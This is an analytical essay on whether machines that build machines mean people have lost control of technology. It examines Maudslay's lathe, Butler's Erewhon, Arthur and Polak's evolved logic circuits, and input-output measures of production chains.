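# Machines that build machines, and whether people still control technology

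## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

Machine tools, such as lathes, drills and milling machines, cut or shape metal and other hard materials. They make the shafts, screws and cylinders that go into engines, looms and presses, and also into more machine tools, so nearly every machine in use today was made with the help of other machines. Since the nineteenth century, writers from the novelist Samuel Butler to the geologist Peter Haff have argued from this and related facts that technology generates itself, and that people's control over it is partly or wholly an illusion. This view combines several claims that rest on different evidence, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

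### Maudslay's lathe and Marx's reading of it

Accurate machinery needs accurate screws, and in the eighteenth century people made large screws by hand. At the Soho works in Birmingham, a workman named Anthony Robinson cut one seven feet long and six inches thick. He wrapped the cylinder in paper marked with slanting lines, punched along the lines to mark the metal, cut out the thread with hammer and chisel, and filed it smooth. A soft-metal nut cast around the half-made thread then guided the cutters that finished it.

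The English engineer Henry Maudslay (1771–1831) moved much of that skill into a lathe, a machine that spins a workpiece against a cutting tool. The Science Museum Group's *Henry Maudslay's original screw-cutting lathe, c.1800* describes a slide rest that holds the tool and a long lead screw that moves the slide rest along the bed. Interchangeable gears called change wheels link the lead screw's rotation to the workpiece's, so the choice of gears sets the spacing of the thread. Maudslay's improved lathe of about 1800 had a lead screw with 30 threads to the inch, so each turn moved the tool one thirtieth of an inch. If the lead screw turns once for every turn of the workpiece, the lathe cuts 30 threads to the inch; if the lead screw turns half as fast, the lathe cuts 60. The steadiness of the worker's hand no longer mattered, though a person still powered the early machine by hand.

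A lathe passes on the errors of its own lead screw, so the first good screw had to come from somewhere else. Maudslay built a separate tool with a slanted knife that cut its own spiral path in hardwood or soft metal. According to the Science Museum Group's *Machine-Screw thread making tool, by Henry Maudslay*, these soft screws served as temporary lead screws while the lathe cut permanent ones in harder steel. The lathe thus made a more durable version of one of its own parts. It was soon making parts for other machines too. The Victorian biographer Samuel Smiles, in *Henry Maudslay*, calls the slide rest "of indispensable value" in producing the parts of the block-making machinery that Maudslay built for the Portsmouth dockyard.

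Karl Marx wrote in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that industry stood on its own feet only when it began "to construct machines by machines". While craftsmen built machines by hand, the supply depended on workers with almost artistic skill, whose numbers could grow only slowly. Marx added that some machines could not be made by hand at all, such as the hydraulic press, the modern power loom and the carding engine, which combs fibres before spinning. Making machines by machine required a source of power that was both strong and "under perfect control", which the steam engine provided, and a way to produce accurate straight lines, planes and cylinders. Marx credited Maudslay's slide rest with meeting the second need, and said it replaced "the hand itself" rather than a particular tool.

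Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, says that writers often wrongly credit Maudslay with inventing the slide rest. Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay*, which reprints a chapter from a 1916 history of toolmaking, traces the lead screw to a French book of 1569 and shows a French slide rest of 1772. Maudslay's advance was to combine the two with change gears in a machine rigid enough for precise work. Building the new machinery still took handwork. To get a flat surface, Maudslay's men rubbed three metal plates against one another and scraped down the high points. "Machines make machines" was therefore a matter of degree from the start, and Marx also described the change as gradual. A footnote in *Capital* reports that only since about 1850 had machines in England made a growing share of the spindles, shuttles and similar working parts used in other machines.

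### The argument in standard form

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Production premise: other machines now do most of the work of making machines.
2. Service premise: much of what machines make or do is for other machines, not for people.
3. Dependence premise: people must meet the needs of the technical system, because they cannot live without it.
4. Conclusion: human control of technology is partly or wholly illusory.

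An illusion of control requires both that people lack control and that they think they have it. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a study of the idea that technology has escaped human control, the political theorist Langdon Winner lists the relevant beliefs: that people know best what they themselves have made, that they firmly control it, and that it is neutral, so any benefit or harm depends on how they use it.

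The production premise alone has no bearing on those beliefs. It concerns how machines are made, which does not settle who controls them. A lathe whose screws were all cut on another lathe still stops when the operator shuts it down. Accounts of technological determinism often blur this distinction. An overview from Aberystwyth University, for example, lists "self-controlling" and "self-generating" side by side, as if the two went together.

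Marx's chapter on machinery quotes two descriptions of the factory by Andrew Ure, an early champion of the system. The first describes workers tending a system of machines, while the second describes a vast automaton with workers among its organs, subordinate to the force that drives it. Marx held that the first description fits every possible large-scale use of machinery, and that the second fits its use by capital. Someone can therefore grant that machines make machines and still say that factory workers lost control to the owners, not to the equipment. Seymour Melman, a critic whom Winner quotes, made the same argument about weapons: "Men may be captives, but only of other men."

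Control can also fail where no machine has made anything. The blogger aelkus, in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, recalls an example from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, in which a person writes a program to play a game. The program can learn to beat the person who wrote it if the legal moves are known, a clear rule scores them, and the program can adjust its play to score higher. So self-generation is neither enough for a loss of control nor necessary for one, and the argument must depend mostly on its other premises.

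The service premise adds a claim about purpose. A baker's oven exists because people want bread, but some machines serve human wants only indirectly. Marx describes a steam-driven boring machine that made cylinders for large steam engines. The cylinder went into an engine, the engine drove a loom, and somebody wore the cloth. Human wants may explain less of what industry does than people assume, but a long chain of production isn't enough to show that. The premise bears on control only if some chains never reach a human want, or if the wants at the end of them are themselves products of the technology. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued for something close to the second possibility in *Seventeenth Century and After*. He held that power engineering and chemistry mostly served old needs such as food, clothing and shelter, whereas electronics serves needs for information and control that industrial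 civilisation itself created. He observed that a computer would have stood idle in the world of a century earlier.

Jonas then moved straight to dependence, saying that today's world "can no longer do without" computers. The argument relies most on this premise, because it turns a fact about machines into a constraint on people. People who need electricity need someone to fuel the power stations, train their staff and repair the lines, whether or not anyone would have chosen that work for its own sake. But dependence alone does not show that people have lost control, since they depend on farming and still decide what to plant. The argument works only if people who cannot give up a system also cannot steer it, and its defenders have to give a reason to think so.

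### Three grades of self-generation

A self-generating system is a set of machines whose outputs include the machines, parts or designs needed to make more machines for the set. This definition covers three quite different achievements.

In the most modest sense, machines build machines by serving as tools. A lathe cuts a screw for another lathe, while people draw up the design, bring the iron, fit the parts together and decide how many to build. Marx's examples are all of this kind.

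A more demanding version of the claim requires machines to make complete copies of themselves. Maudslay's firm, which employed several hundred men, built nearly all of its own lathes. The lathes turned and threaded metal, but they did not cast their own iron supports, forge their own bars or assemble themselves. Making more lathes took the workshop and its workers as well as the existing lathes. Closure is the degree to which a production system supplies its own parts, energy and instructions. A machine that copied itself with no outside help would have full closure.

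In the remaining grade, machines design their successors, producing a new design rather than another copy of the old one. An AI system that designed the next AI system would qualify. Maudslay's lathe was improved when it cut itself a steel lead screw, but this doesn't qualify because Maudslay thought of the improvement.

These grades are not successive steps. A machine could design a successor that only a large human workforce could build, and another could copy itself indefinitely without changing its design. Machine tools displace manual skill, whereas self-copying would displace the labour of supply and assembly, and designing successors would displace the choice of what to make next. Evidence of machine tools in use is therefore not evidence that machines copy or redesign themselves.

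### Three senses of control, and who holds it

Operating control is a person's ability to start, stop and correct a particular machine. Directing control is people's ability to decide which technologies to build and for what purpose. The power to withdraw is a society's ability to give up a technology it already uses. People have some of these kinds of control over an electricity grid, but not all of them.

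On 28 April 2025 the engineers running the grids of Spain and Portugal lost operating control of them. In about 90 seconds, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, the whole national load in each case, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The failure affected around 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found that a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control and sudden disconnections of generators pushed voltage up quickly, which made more generators disconnect. Engineers restored supply, and with it operating control, in 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

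Directing control continued during the blackout. The Spanish state still decides what should feed its grid, and it plans to phase out nuclear power. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report in Euronews that the blackout raised doubts about that plan and about the country's reliance on renewable energy, though the government and some experts deny that either exposed the grid to failure. The dispute matters only because a government can change the energy mix.

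Spain can decide what supplies its grid far more easily than it can withdraw from using one. ENTSO-E recommends stronger operating practice, better monitoring and closer coordination, which are all ways to run the existing grid better. A country that gave up its grid would need another way to pump water, keep food cold and light its hospitals.

Each of these powers belongs to somebody, and "people" can mean a single operator, a firm, a state or humanity as a whole. On the grid, a householder can switch off a kettle, an engineer can disconnect a line, a company can decide to build a power station, and a government can forbid it. When one of them has control, another may lack it. aelkus retells the story of Jessica, a teenager based on a composite of real cases, who has an old laptop that she cannot afford to protect. An intruder ends up recording her through its camera and microphone, so the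 laptop is still under human control even though Jessica has lost control of it.

The difference between a state and humanity matters most for withdrawing a technology. Marx describes what happened to the ribbon loom, which let one untrained boy do the work of many weavers. Leiden's town council prohibited it after riots, the Hamburg senate had it burnt in public, and an imperial edict of 1685 banned it throughout Germany. Meanwhile, the Dutch authorities had permitted it under conditions from 1661, and it was spreading in England. Saxony openly allowed it in 1765. Towns and states did without the loom for decades, but Europe as a whole never did, and no authority could have decided the matter for Europe, let alone for humanity.

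### What evidence would bear on each premise

| Premise | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Machines carry out most steps in making machines, from materials to repair, and output holds up with few people present | Human skill, labour or judgement remains necessary at many steps |
| Service | A large share of output goes to machines and never reaches a human want, or reaches only wants that technology created | Most output leads, through however many steps, to something people wanted anyway |
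| Dependence | Societies that try to give up a system suffer losses they cannot bear, and have to return to it | Societies give up systems without disaster, or replace them with others |

The production premise needs a measure before anyone can test it, and different measures can give different results. Machines might do nine tenths of the cutting on a part while wages make up half its cost. Which stages of production are counted matters as much as the measure. A factory floor with nobody on it is weaker evidence than it appears if people outside the building design the product, mine the metal and repair the robots.

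The service premise is hard to test because it is difficult to trace a good to the want it finally meets. Statistics can follow the good from one industry to the next, but a sale between two firms does not show whose want that is. Jonas's version is even harder to test, because it requires distinguishing needs that technology created from old needs in a new form. For example, a telephone call to a relative could count as either.

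Evidence on dependence has to distinguish being unable to give up a technology from being unwilling to. The end of the ribbon-loom bans supports the premise only if the authorities had no workable choice, not if they simply came to prefer cheap ribbon. The rarity of withdrawal is also weak evidence, since people who believe they are helpless seldom try. According to the Aberystwyth University overview, critics of the doctrine suspect that believing it makes it come true. The overview also quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who complained in 1976 that even highly placed managers were presenting themselves as "innocent victims of a technology for which they accept no responsibility".

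## Does technology reproduce itself if people are needed at every step?

Samuel Butler (1835–1902) thought it could. He came to the idea by reading Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while farming sheep in New Zealand, and in 1863 he wrote to a Christchurch newspaper about machines that would evolve until people were to them what horses and dogs are to people. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, traces the idea through two more essays to *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed its machinery. Three chapters present the treatise that persuaded the Erewhonians to destroy it. Butler attributed the argument to an invented writer and had a second one answer it, and critics disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin's theory or criticise it.

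### The bee and the clover

The Erewhonian treatise *The Book of the Machines* argues that machines could become a new form of life. It reasons that conscious animals descended from things without consciousness, so conscious machines could too, unless machines cannot reproduce. It says that machines' lack of a means of reproducing is "only apparent".

He gives his reasons in the next chapter, *The Machines*. He argues that a machine has a reproductive system if it can systematically produce another machine, and that other machines systematically produce nearly every machine. People have to set them to work, but red clover also needs bumblebees to fertilise it, and nobody concludes that clover cannot reproduce. People are part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way that the bee is part of the clover's.

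A second objection is that machines do not produce their own kind. Thimbles, for example, are made by machines and not by other thimbles. The writer replies that living things do not always directly produce their own kind either, since a butterfly's egg becomes a caterpillar and most ants in a colony never breed. He calls a steam engine "a city or society" of parts, each with its own special breeders. By this account, Maudslay's lathes bred screws. The writer concedes that machines so far have only the beginnings of a true reproductive system. His definition covers machines that serve as tools for making other machines, which is much less than the complete self-copying that the mathematician John von Neumann later described on paper.

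The clover comparison also leaves open whether people control technology. A bee visits clover for food and has no plans for the plant. A farmer who breeds cattle is just as necessary to their reproduction, but decides which bull to use. Machines could need people in either way, so to show a lack of control, the Erewhonian has to show that people are like the bee.

He tries to close the gap with an argument about competition. Machines cannot struggle with one another, so people do it for them by adopting the better ones and scrapping the rest, and anyone who doesn't falls behind. Machines, he says, "serve that they may rule". This argument is more serious, but it no longer depends on reproduction, since a mill owner who keeps old looms may go bankrupt whether machines or craftsmen built the new ones. Haff and the sociologist Jacques Ellul later based their own arguments on similar pressures.

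The second Erewhonian writer describes the same facts in the opposite way. He says in the treatise's last chapter that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view, a toolmaker who builds a lathe is extending the human body, and there is no second species to reproduce. Butler had argued much the same in an 1865 essay. Both descriptions fit the facts about how machines are made, so those facts can't be used to choose between them.

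### Can something dependent have aims of its own?

In *Humans Are the Sex Organs of Technology*, a post on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly compares people's role in reproducing technology to a bee's role in pollinating plants. "Technium" is his word for technology as a whole, which he holds has its own agenda. He admits that no technology yet reproduces or sustains itself without people, but he argues that technology can depend on people and still have its own agenda. Human minds would die without their bodies, he says, yet they have aims that the rest of biology lacks. A two-year-old child likewise depends on its parents for everything and still makes demands on them.

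These examples show that a dependent thing can have aims, but not that the technium has any. Parents credit a child with wants because it cries, reaches for things and refuses them, and Kelly needs comparable evidence for the technium. He offers a feedback loop in which technology makes people richer and gives them leisure to consume, their consumption leads to more technology, and keeping all of it going takes still more. He calls this the kind of strategy that a system with its own agenda would develop. But a forest fire also produces the heat that spreads it, and it has no agenda, so a feedback loop isn't enough to show a purpose.

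Kelly also expects technology to become far more autonomous as it matures. The comparison with a child makes that sound natural, because children grow up. Finding out whether machines will need less human help requires looking at factories and design offices.

### Technology out of technology

In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an extract from his 2009 book *The Nature of Technology*, the economist W. Brian Arthur argues that technology creates itself, in the sense that existing technologies make every new one possible. He does not claim that technology has aims. His main example is the triode, a vacuum tube to which Lee de Forest added a third electrode in the early 1900s. De Forest hoped that it would amplify radio signals, but on its own it did not. In 1911 and 1912 several engineers, including de Forest, combined it with ordinary circuit parts and got a working amplifier.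 A slightly different combination gave an oscillator, which generates pure radio waves, and further combinations led to modern transmitters and broadcasting. The triode could also act as a switch. Engineers wired such switches into logic circuits, and logic circuits into early computers.

Arthur argues that even penicillin, which came from a mould, depended on existing technology, because turning Fleming's discovery into a treatment required methods of isolating, purifying and producing the active substance. A society without those methods could not have had the drug.

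In this sense, Arthur says, technology "creates itself out of itself", much as a coral reef builds itself through the activities of small organisms. He adds that this does not mean technology is conscious or uses people for its own purposes, and that the description holds only if "we bracket human activity and take it as given". Because the claim sets human activity aside from the start, it cannot be used to show that human activity matters little.

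The triode story does support a more modest point about directing control. People choose among the things that existing technology makes possible, and their choices change what becomes possible later. De Forest and the other engineers knew what they wanted from the next circuit, but nobody planned the route from a radio detector to a computer. A government in 1850 could not have decided to build a broadcasting network, because the parts did not exist.

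Arthur describes technology as autopoietic, or self-producing. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word for living things and defined it more strictly. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually makes its own components. Their interactions keep the network running and set it apart as a distinct unit. A cell makes the enzymes that run its chemistry and the membrane that encloses it. Autopoiesis is different from reproduction, since a mule cannot breed but its body constantly renews itself. Maturana and Varela called systems that make something other than themselves allopoietic. A car factory is allopoietic because it makes cars rather than its own parts. When its presses and robots wear out, its owners have to buy new ones.

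Industry as a whole may be a better thing to test than a single factory. It comes closer to meeting the definition, because steelworks, builders and robot makers together produce new car factories. But people staff all of those firms, and industry does not manufacture people as a cell manufactures enzymes. If people are not counted as part of the system, it fails the test because it cannot make something it needs to run. It may pass if they are counted, but it is then a system of people and machines, and its ability to maintain itself would not show that the machines control the people.

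### The Arthur–Polak experiment

In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) tested whether complicated technology could arise without a designer. They used logic circuits, which turn inputs of 1s and 0s into outputs of 1s and 0s. Their program usually began with a single component, the NAND gate, which gives 0 when both of its inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise.

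The researchers also listed needs, meaning logical functions that would be useful to have. The list had 12 kinds of function, most in several sizes. The simplest was NOT, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and one of the hardest was adding two 8-bit numbers. A truth table, which gives the correct output for every possible input, defined each need exactly.

At each step the program took between 2 and 12 components, wired them together at random and compared the result with the list. It kept a new circuit if it came closer to one of the truth tables than any earlier circuit had, or if it did the same job as an existing circuit with fewer or cheaper components. The new circuit then replaced the old one, including inside other circuits, and became a building block for later steps.

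Within 250,000 steps, the program had produced a circuit that adds two 4-bit numbers, another that checks whether two 4-bit numbers are equal, and eight-input versions of AND, OR and exclusive-OR, though not all in the same run. Discoveries came in bursts separated by long quiet periods. Once the program had found OR, for example, larger versions soon followed. The order of discovery varied between runs, so different runs built the same function from different parts. Sometimes a better circuit made an older one obsolete, along with the components that only the older one had used.

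The 8-bit adder shows how much the list mattered. It needs 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and the number of functions such a circuit could compute has more than 177,000 digits. Only one of those functions is addition, so a random search would have almost no chance of finding it. The program found it within 64,000 steps after Arthur and Polak had cut the list to needs they considered useful for building adders. With more general lists, some runs took over 675,000 steps to reach even a 4-bit adder. Arthur's *An Experiment in Evolution*, a later account for general readers, reports that several runs produced an 8-bit adder but doesn't mention that the list was shortened.

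The intermediate needs were essential. A full adder adds two bits and a digit carried over from the previous column. When Arthur and Polak removed it from the shortened list, the program did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. The program also did worse when they replaced the intermediate needs with random truth tables of the same size. It could reach complicated circuits only where simpler ones on the list led towards them.

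Arthur writes that nobody intervened once he and Polak had pressed the return button, and that someone who opened the computer afterwards might suspect an intelligent designer inside. Nobody designed the adder, but he and Polak had decided beforehand that adders were worth having and that near misses were worth keeping. They also had the program put any circuit that met a need exactly into the same pool as the NAND gate, and draw half of its components from that pool. They acknowledge that the needs should ideally have come from agents living in the artificial world, and say they wrote a list to avoid that complication.

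In the experiment, two people who designed none of the resulting circuits could still determine which ones appeared, and how soon, by editing a list. Governments and customers may be able to influence technology in a similar way without understanding how it works.

Suyama and Sato (2020), in *Investigation into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, reran a modified version of the program, again with goals they had fixed in advance. Their single-agent runs matched the original results. They also tested groups of agents that pooled their circuits after each trial. All 20 groups of eight met all 16 goals within 100,000 trials, while none of the 20 single agents did. Inventions came quickly after an agent built a circuit that met a goal, then slowed as the uses of that circuit ran out. The extra agents sped up the search but had no part in choosing its goals.

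Arthur and Polak note that technologies themselves create some needs, as Jonas had argued about computers, but in their program no circuit ever added to the list of needs. If technologies create many of the needs in a real economy, people have less influence over technology's direction than the two researchers had over their circuits. The experiment cannot show how many needs arise this way.

### Who picks the combinations?

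In *Explaining Technology* (2023), Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues draw a much bolder conclusion than Arthur does from the idea that new technologies combine existing ones. They argue that the Industrial Revolution was inevitable once the process behind it had begun, at least two thousand years ago. Their model predicts how many kinds of goods an economy will have by taking the present number and adding the new goods that come from modifying or combining existing ones. To estimate the new goods, it counts the possible combinations of each size, keeps the fraction that people would find plausible enough to try, and multiplies by the chance that an attempt succeeds.

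The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of goods. Ten goods make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, while twenty goods make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Even if people try only a tiny fraction of these combinations, a long period of near-stagnation ends in explosive growth. Koppl and colleagues report that this pattern matches two thousand years of data on world output, and they test the model against American patents.

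Human judgement enters the model only through the fraction that people try and the chance that a trial works. The economist Arthur Diamond objects in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* (2026) that the model holds both constant, and so rules out human influence by assumption. He thinks they depend on laws, funding and the persistence of inventors. He points out that Koppl and colleagues accept that weak property rights held back innovation in medieval China. If bad institutions can push either number close to zero, the explosion was not inevitable. The model's match with the historical record doesn't answer this objection, because a model with constant values can fit what happened even if people could have changed those values.

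In *Technology*, Felin and Singell ask how anyone finds a useful combination. Fifty elements allow more than a quadrillion combinations, and testing them all at one a minute would take over two billion years. They conclude that inventors must first narrow the search, using theories about what might work. The Wright brothers did not try to fly by combining locomotives, ink pots and mustard seeds, an example Felin and Singell take from Koppl and colleagues.

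Some of the same researchers had written elsewhere that people take technology rather than make it, just as Shakespeare took nearly all of his language from others. Felin and Singell answer that people still read Shakespeare because of what he did with the words. This is a good reply to any argument that people don't direct technology because its components are old, since the age of the parts does not show whether somebody chose the arrangement, or why.

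Their case against blind search is weaker. They calculate that a monkey at a 50-key typewriter would have about one chance in 98 quadrillion of typing "technology" in ten keystrokes. But this assumes the monkey must get every letter right in one attempt. If each correct letter were kept as it was typed, the word would take about 500 keystrokes on average. Arthur and Polak's program succeeded in a similar way, by keeping partial successes. Such a process can work without a theory of how to build the result, but it still needs some standard for recognising progress.

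In human affairs, according to the engineer Edward Lee, that standard comes largely from users and their culture. He writes in *Are We Losing Control?* that for most of his forty years in engineering he regarded his software as the product of his own decisions, a belief he now calls "digital creationism". He argues that programming languages, libraries and other tools shape a program more than its author's deliberate choices do, and that the program's success depends at least as much on the culture into which the author releases it. In his account, engineers merely supply mutations, and technology and people change each other, as when Facebook alters its users, who then alter Facebook. Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, disagrees about the mechanism and says that combining existing building blocks is not Darwinian at all.

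Lee borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that Breton fishermen copied their boats from other boats. Bad boats sank and nobody copied them, so Alain concluded that the sea had shaped the boats. The American botanist Asa Gray had also compared boats to evolving species in 1860, but in his version people did the selecting. They altered boats as needs arose and ideas occurred to them, and kept the best kind for each use. Each account describes only part of the selection. The sea eliminates boats that leak, but nobody would copy a seaworthy boat that was useless for fishing. Human purposes can therefore shape a technology even when no individual designs it.

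Lee bases his claim that tools outweigh deliberate decisions on his experience, and he measures neither. His conclusion is also milder than his statement "We never had control" suggests. He recommends incentives, penalties, public education and perhaps stronger libel laws, and compares the effect to redirecting a supertanker by gentle nudging. People who can do that have some control over direction, but they cannot specify the result in advance or act as one. Lee also thinks it absurd to imagine 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything.

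Technology has already influenced the people who nudge it, which is a harder problem for the idea that humans direct it. Butler's Erewhonian makes a similar point about an engine driver, who can stop the train whenever he pleases but pleases to do so only where others have told him to, because his employers provide his food and warmth. He has operating control, while the people who set his stops have directing control. The Erewhonian then asks whether those who direct the driver are any freer, and Butler's narrator omits the reply as too obscure. On the Erewhonian's own principles they cannot be, since he believes that earlier causes fix everything anyone does. But the same would be true of a shepherd who had never seen a machine, so the argument cannot show that machines took control away from anybody.

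## How much of what industry makes is made for other machines?

The service premise claims that much of what industry makes goes to equip other machines, which may be true even if people choose which technologies to build. No statistical office measures this directly, but national accounts record how much firms sell to one another. Economists use those records to estimate how many stages of production separate a worker's labour from a finished good.

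### An economy with two industries

An input–output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. Intermediate goods are goods that a firm buys and uses up in making something else, such as a baker's flour. All other purchases are final demand, which covers consumption, government purchases, investment and exports. The St. Louis Fed's *Gross Output by Industry* (2026), which republishes official US figures, defines an industry's gross output as its sales to final users plus its sales to other industries. GDP leaves out sales between industries.

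Imagine an economy with only machine makers and bakers. Bakers spend half their income on labour and half on machines. Machine makers spend 60% on labour and 40% on one another's products. Nobody makes a profit or trades abroad, and the machines wear out within a year, so they count as intermediate goods. If households buy $120 of bread and nothing else, the table looks like this:

| Seller | To machine makers | To bakers | To households | Gross output |
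|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine makers | $40 | $60 | $0 | $100 |
| Bakers | $0 | $0 | $120 | $120 |
| Workers (wages) | $60 | $60 | | |

Gross output is $220, while GDP is the $120 of bread. Of the $100 of machines, $40 stays within the machine industry. A supporter of the service premise could point to that $40 as machinery made to make machinery. An opponent could reply that the machine makers would have no customers if nobody ate bread. Both would be right about this economy, so a large volume of sales between producers does not establish whether the premise is true.

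### Counting the steps back to labour

McNerney, Savoie and colleagues (2018), in *How production networks amplify economic growth*, measure the length of production chains with a number called the output multiplier. For an industry i, it is

L_i = 1 + Σ_j a_ji L_j

where a_ji is the fraction of industry i's spending that goes on good j. The formula counts one step for the industry's own work and adds the multipliers of the goods it buys, each weighted by its share of spending. Spending on labour adds nothing further, because there the chain has reached a household.

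For the machine makers, L = 1 + 0.4L, so L is 1 divided by 0.6, or 1.67. The bakers spend half their money on goods with a multiplier of 1.67, so their multiplier is 1 + (0.5 × 1.67), or 1.83. Following a single dollar gives the same answer. When a machine maker spends a dollar, it has a 60% chance of going to a worker and a 40% chance of going to another machine maker, who spends it in the same proportions. On average, the dollar passes through 1.67 firms before it becomes a wage.

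To get a figure for the whole economy, McNerney and colleagues average the industries' multipliers, weighting each by its share of final demand. In an economy without foreign trade, that average equals gross output divided by GDP. In this example it is 220 divided by 120, or 1.83, the same as the bakers' multiplier because households buy only bread.

McNerney and colleagues applied the method to data from 1995 to 2009 for 35 industries in each of 40 countries, which together produced more than 85% of world GDP. Averaged across countries, the multiplier was 3.63 for transport equipment, 3.37 for machinery, 2.29 for health and social work, and 1.07 for households that employ domestic staff. China's economy-wide average was 4.26 and that of the United States was 2.52. China had more manufacturing, which tends to involve many stages, and its industries spent a smaller share of their money on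 labour. Chinese farms were an exception to the country's pattern of long chains because they still relied heavily on workers, whereas American farms were highly mechanised and had multipliers close to those of manufacturers.

The study was mainly about economic growth. If a steelworks becomes more efficient, it can sell steel for less, the toolmaker who buys the steel can sell lathes for less, and so on down the chain. A good with more stages behind it therefore has more chances to become cheaper. Each extra stage was associated with prices falling about 1.6 percentage points a year faster relative to wages, although chain length explained only 13% of the variation between industries. The average industry gained more from its suppliers' improvements than from its own. Countries with longer chains also grew faster, with a correlation of 0.53, partly because their industries tended to improve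 faster anyway.

These results are evidence against one version of the service premise, in which long production chains carry industry's output away from people. Over those 14 years, the goods with the longest chains tended to become more affordable for someone living on a wage. McNerney and colleagues also expect that as a country grows richer, its chains will lengthen while it builds up manufacturing and then shorten as services take over, though their data did not include the poorest countries.

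More recent official figures allow a rough estimate for the United States. In the year to March 2026, private industries' gross output averaged $47.6 trillion at an annual rate, according to the St. Louis Fed, whose figures for the federal government add $1.7 trillion. Value added in all sectors, another way of measuring GDP, was $30.9 trillion in the St. Louis Fed's *All Sectors; Gross Value Added (IMA), Transactions* (2026). Gross output was therefore 1.59 times GDP. The true ratio is higher because the output figures leave out state and local government. So for every dollar of GDP, American producers bought at least 59 cents' worth of goods and services to use up in production.

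The ratio is not directly comparable with the study's 2.52, because McNerney and colleagues traced imported inputs back through foreign industries, including China's. They also calculated their multipliers in two ways, and the multipliers are larger when only wages count as reaching a household than when profits count too.

### Why the multiplier cannot settle the question

The multiplier is calculated by counting backwards along each chain until it reaches a household, so every chain ends with people by definition. If the machine makers cut labour to 10% of their spending and bought the rest from one another, their multiplier would rise to 10. At 1% it would be 100, and with no labour the equation would have no solution. A very high multiplier would therefore suggest that people were doing little of the work, but not that they were getting little of the benefit, since the machines might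 still be making bread.

McNerney and colleagues compare the multiplier to a species' position in a food web, where plants have level 1 and an animal that eats only plants has level 2. A hawk's level depends on what it eats, not on what eats it. An industry's multiplier likewise depends on its suppliers, so it is limited as evidence for the service premise, which concerns the industry's customers.

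Another measure, upstreamness, counts the steps from an industry to final use. *Measuring the Upstreamness of Production and Trade Flows* (2012), by the economists Pol Antràs and Davin Chor and two colleagues, defines it. An industry that sells only to final users scores 1. Any other industry scores 1 plus the average upstreamness of its buyers, weighted by how much each buys, with final users counted as zero.

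In the two-industry economy, the bakers' upstreamness is 1. The machine makers sell 60% of their output to bakers and 40% to one another, so U = 1 + (0.6 × 1) + 0.4U, which gives 2.67. The two measures rank the industries in opposite orders because bread has more production behind it, while machines are further from final consumption. Upstreamness is therefore the better guide to the service premise.

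The national ratio of gross output to GDP cannot take its place. In a closed economy, that ratio is the average length of chains in both directions, and it doesn't separately show who the customers are. Each industry in the example pays $60 in wages, so the wage-weighted average upstreamness is halfway between 1 and 2.67, or 1.83, the same number as before.

Neither measure separates machines from the other things firms buy. If the machine makers in the example were lawyers who spent 40% of their income on other lawyers, every figure would be the same. In the data that McNerney and colleagues used, food, drink and tobacco had an average multiplier of 3.44, slightly above machinery's. According to the St. Louis Fed, US service industries produced $36.6 trillion of private gross output in the third quarter of 2025, about 77% of the total. These industries include utilities, transport, banking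 and health care. Much of what American producers sell to one another is therefore not machinery, so the ratio of 1.59 doesn't measure how much machines make for other machines.

### When a machine counts as a final good

A more serious problem with using these measures to test the premise is that national accounts include investment in final demand. Investment includes purchases of capital, meaning goods that producers use for more than a year. A bakery's flour is thus an intermediate good but its oven is a final one, even though the bakery wants the oven only for what it bakes. The classification also depends on the buyer. Hertwich, Liu and Jiang (2025) explain in *Critical Review of Climate and Resource Costs and Benefits of Machinery* that a dishwasher counts as consumption if a household buys it and as capital if a service company does.

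Suppose the bakers and machine makers use machines that last for several years, but still buy $100 worth every year. The accounts now record those purchases as investment, so GDP rises from $120 to $220, equal to gross output, and the ratio of gross output to GDP falls from 1.83 to 1. The machine makers' upstreamness falls from 2.67 to 1, as if they sold straight to consumers. Both measures fall even though the same people are making the same things for the same customers. This is the case the service premise is about, where one producer's machine equips another producer.

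A better starting point is how final demand divides between consumption and investment. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of American economic activity (Wiseman 2026, *US economy expanded at sluggish 1.5% pace in second quarter*). Across countries, Hertwich and colleagues put investment at between 15% and 45% of GDP, typically around 20%. Machinery and equipment, not counting vehicles, made up 20% of the world's investment in 2019. So in a typical country, new machines for producers would amount to about 4% of GDP. The rest of investment includes buildings, roads, vehicles and software.

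Consumers can still benefit from even that 4%, since a bakery recovers the cost of an oven through the price of bread over the years that the oven works. For this reason the economist Robert Barro has argued that GDP counts investment twice, once when a firm produces the capital good and again when another firm uses it in production. Hertwich and colleagues call investment deferred consumption. But a one-year table cannot show whether that consumption ever happens. In any single year, the accounts of an economy that keeps using new machines to make more machines might look like those of a country building factories to make shoes the next year. Telling them apart would require tracking consumption over decades. The difference matters a great deal in a country like China, which invests 40% of its GDP.

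### Who buys the machines?

The premise would have strong support if machine makers bought most of the machines. The ordinary accounts cannot show whether they do, because they put nearly all machinery purchases in a single investment column without identifying the buyer. A capital flow table records which industry buys capital goods from which. Such tables are rare and almost all American, according to Sampson's *Constructing Capital Flow Tables*. Sampson has built a set for Germany covering 2000 to 2014.

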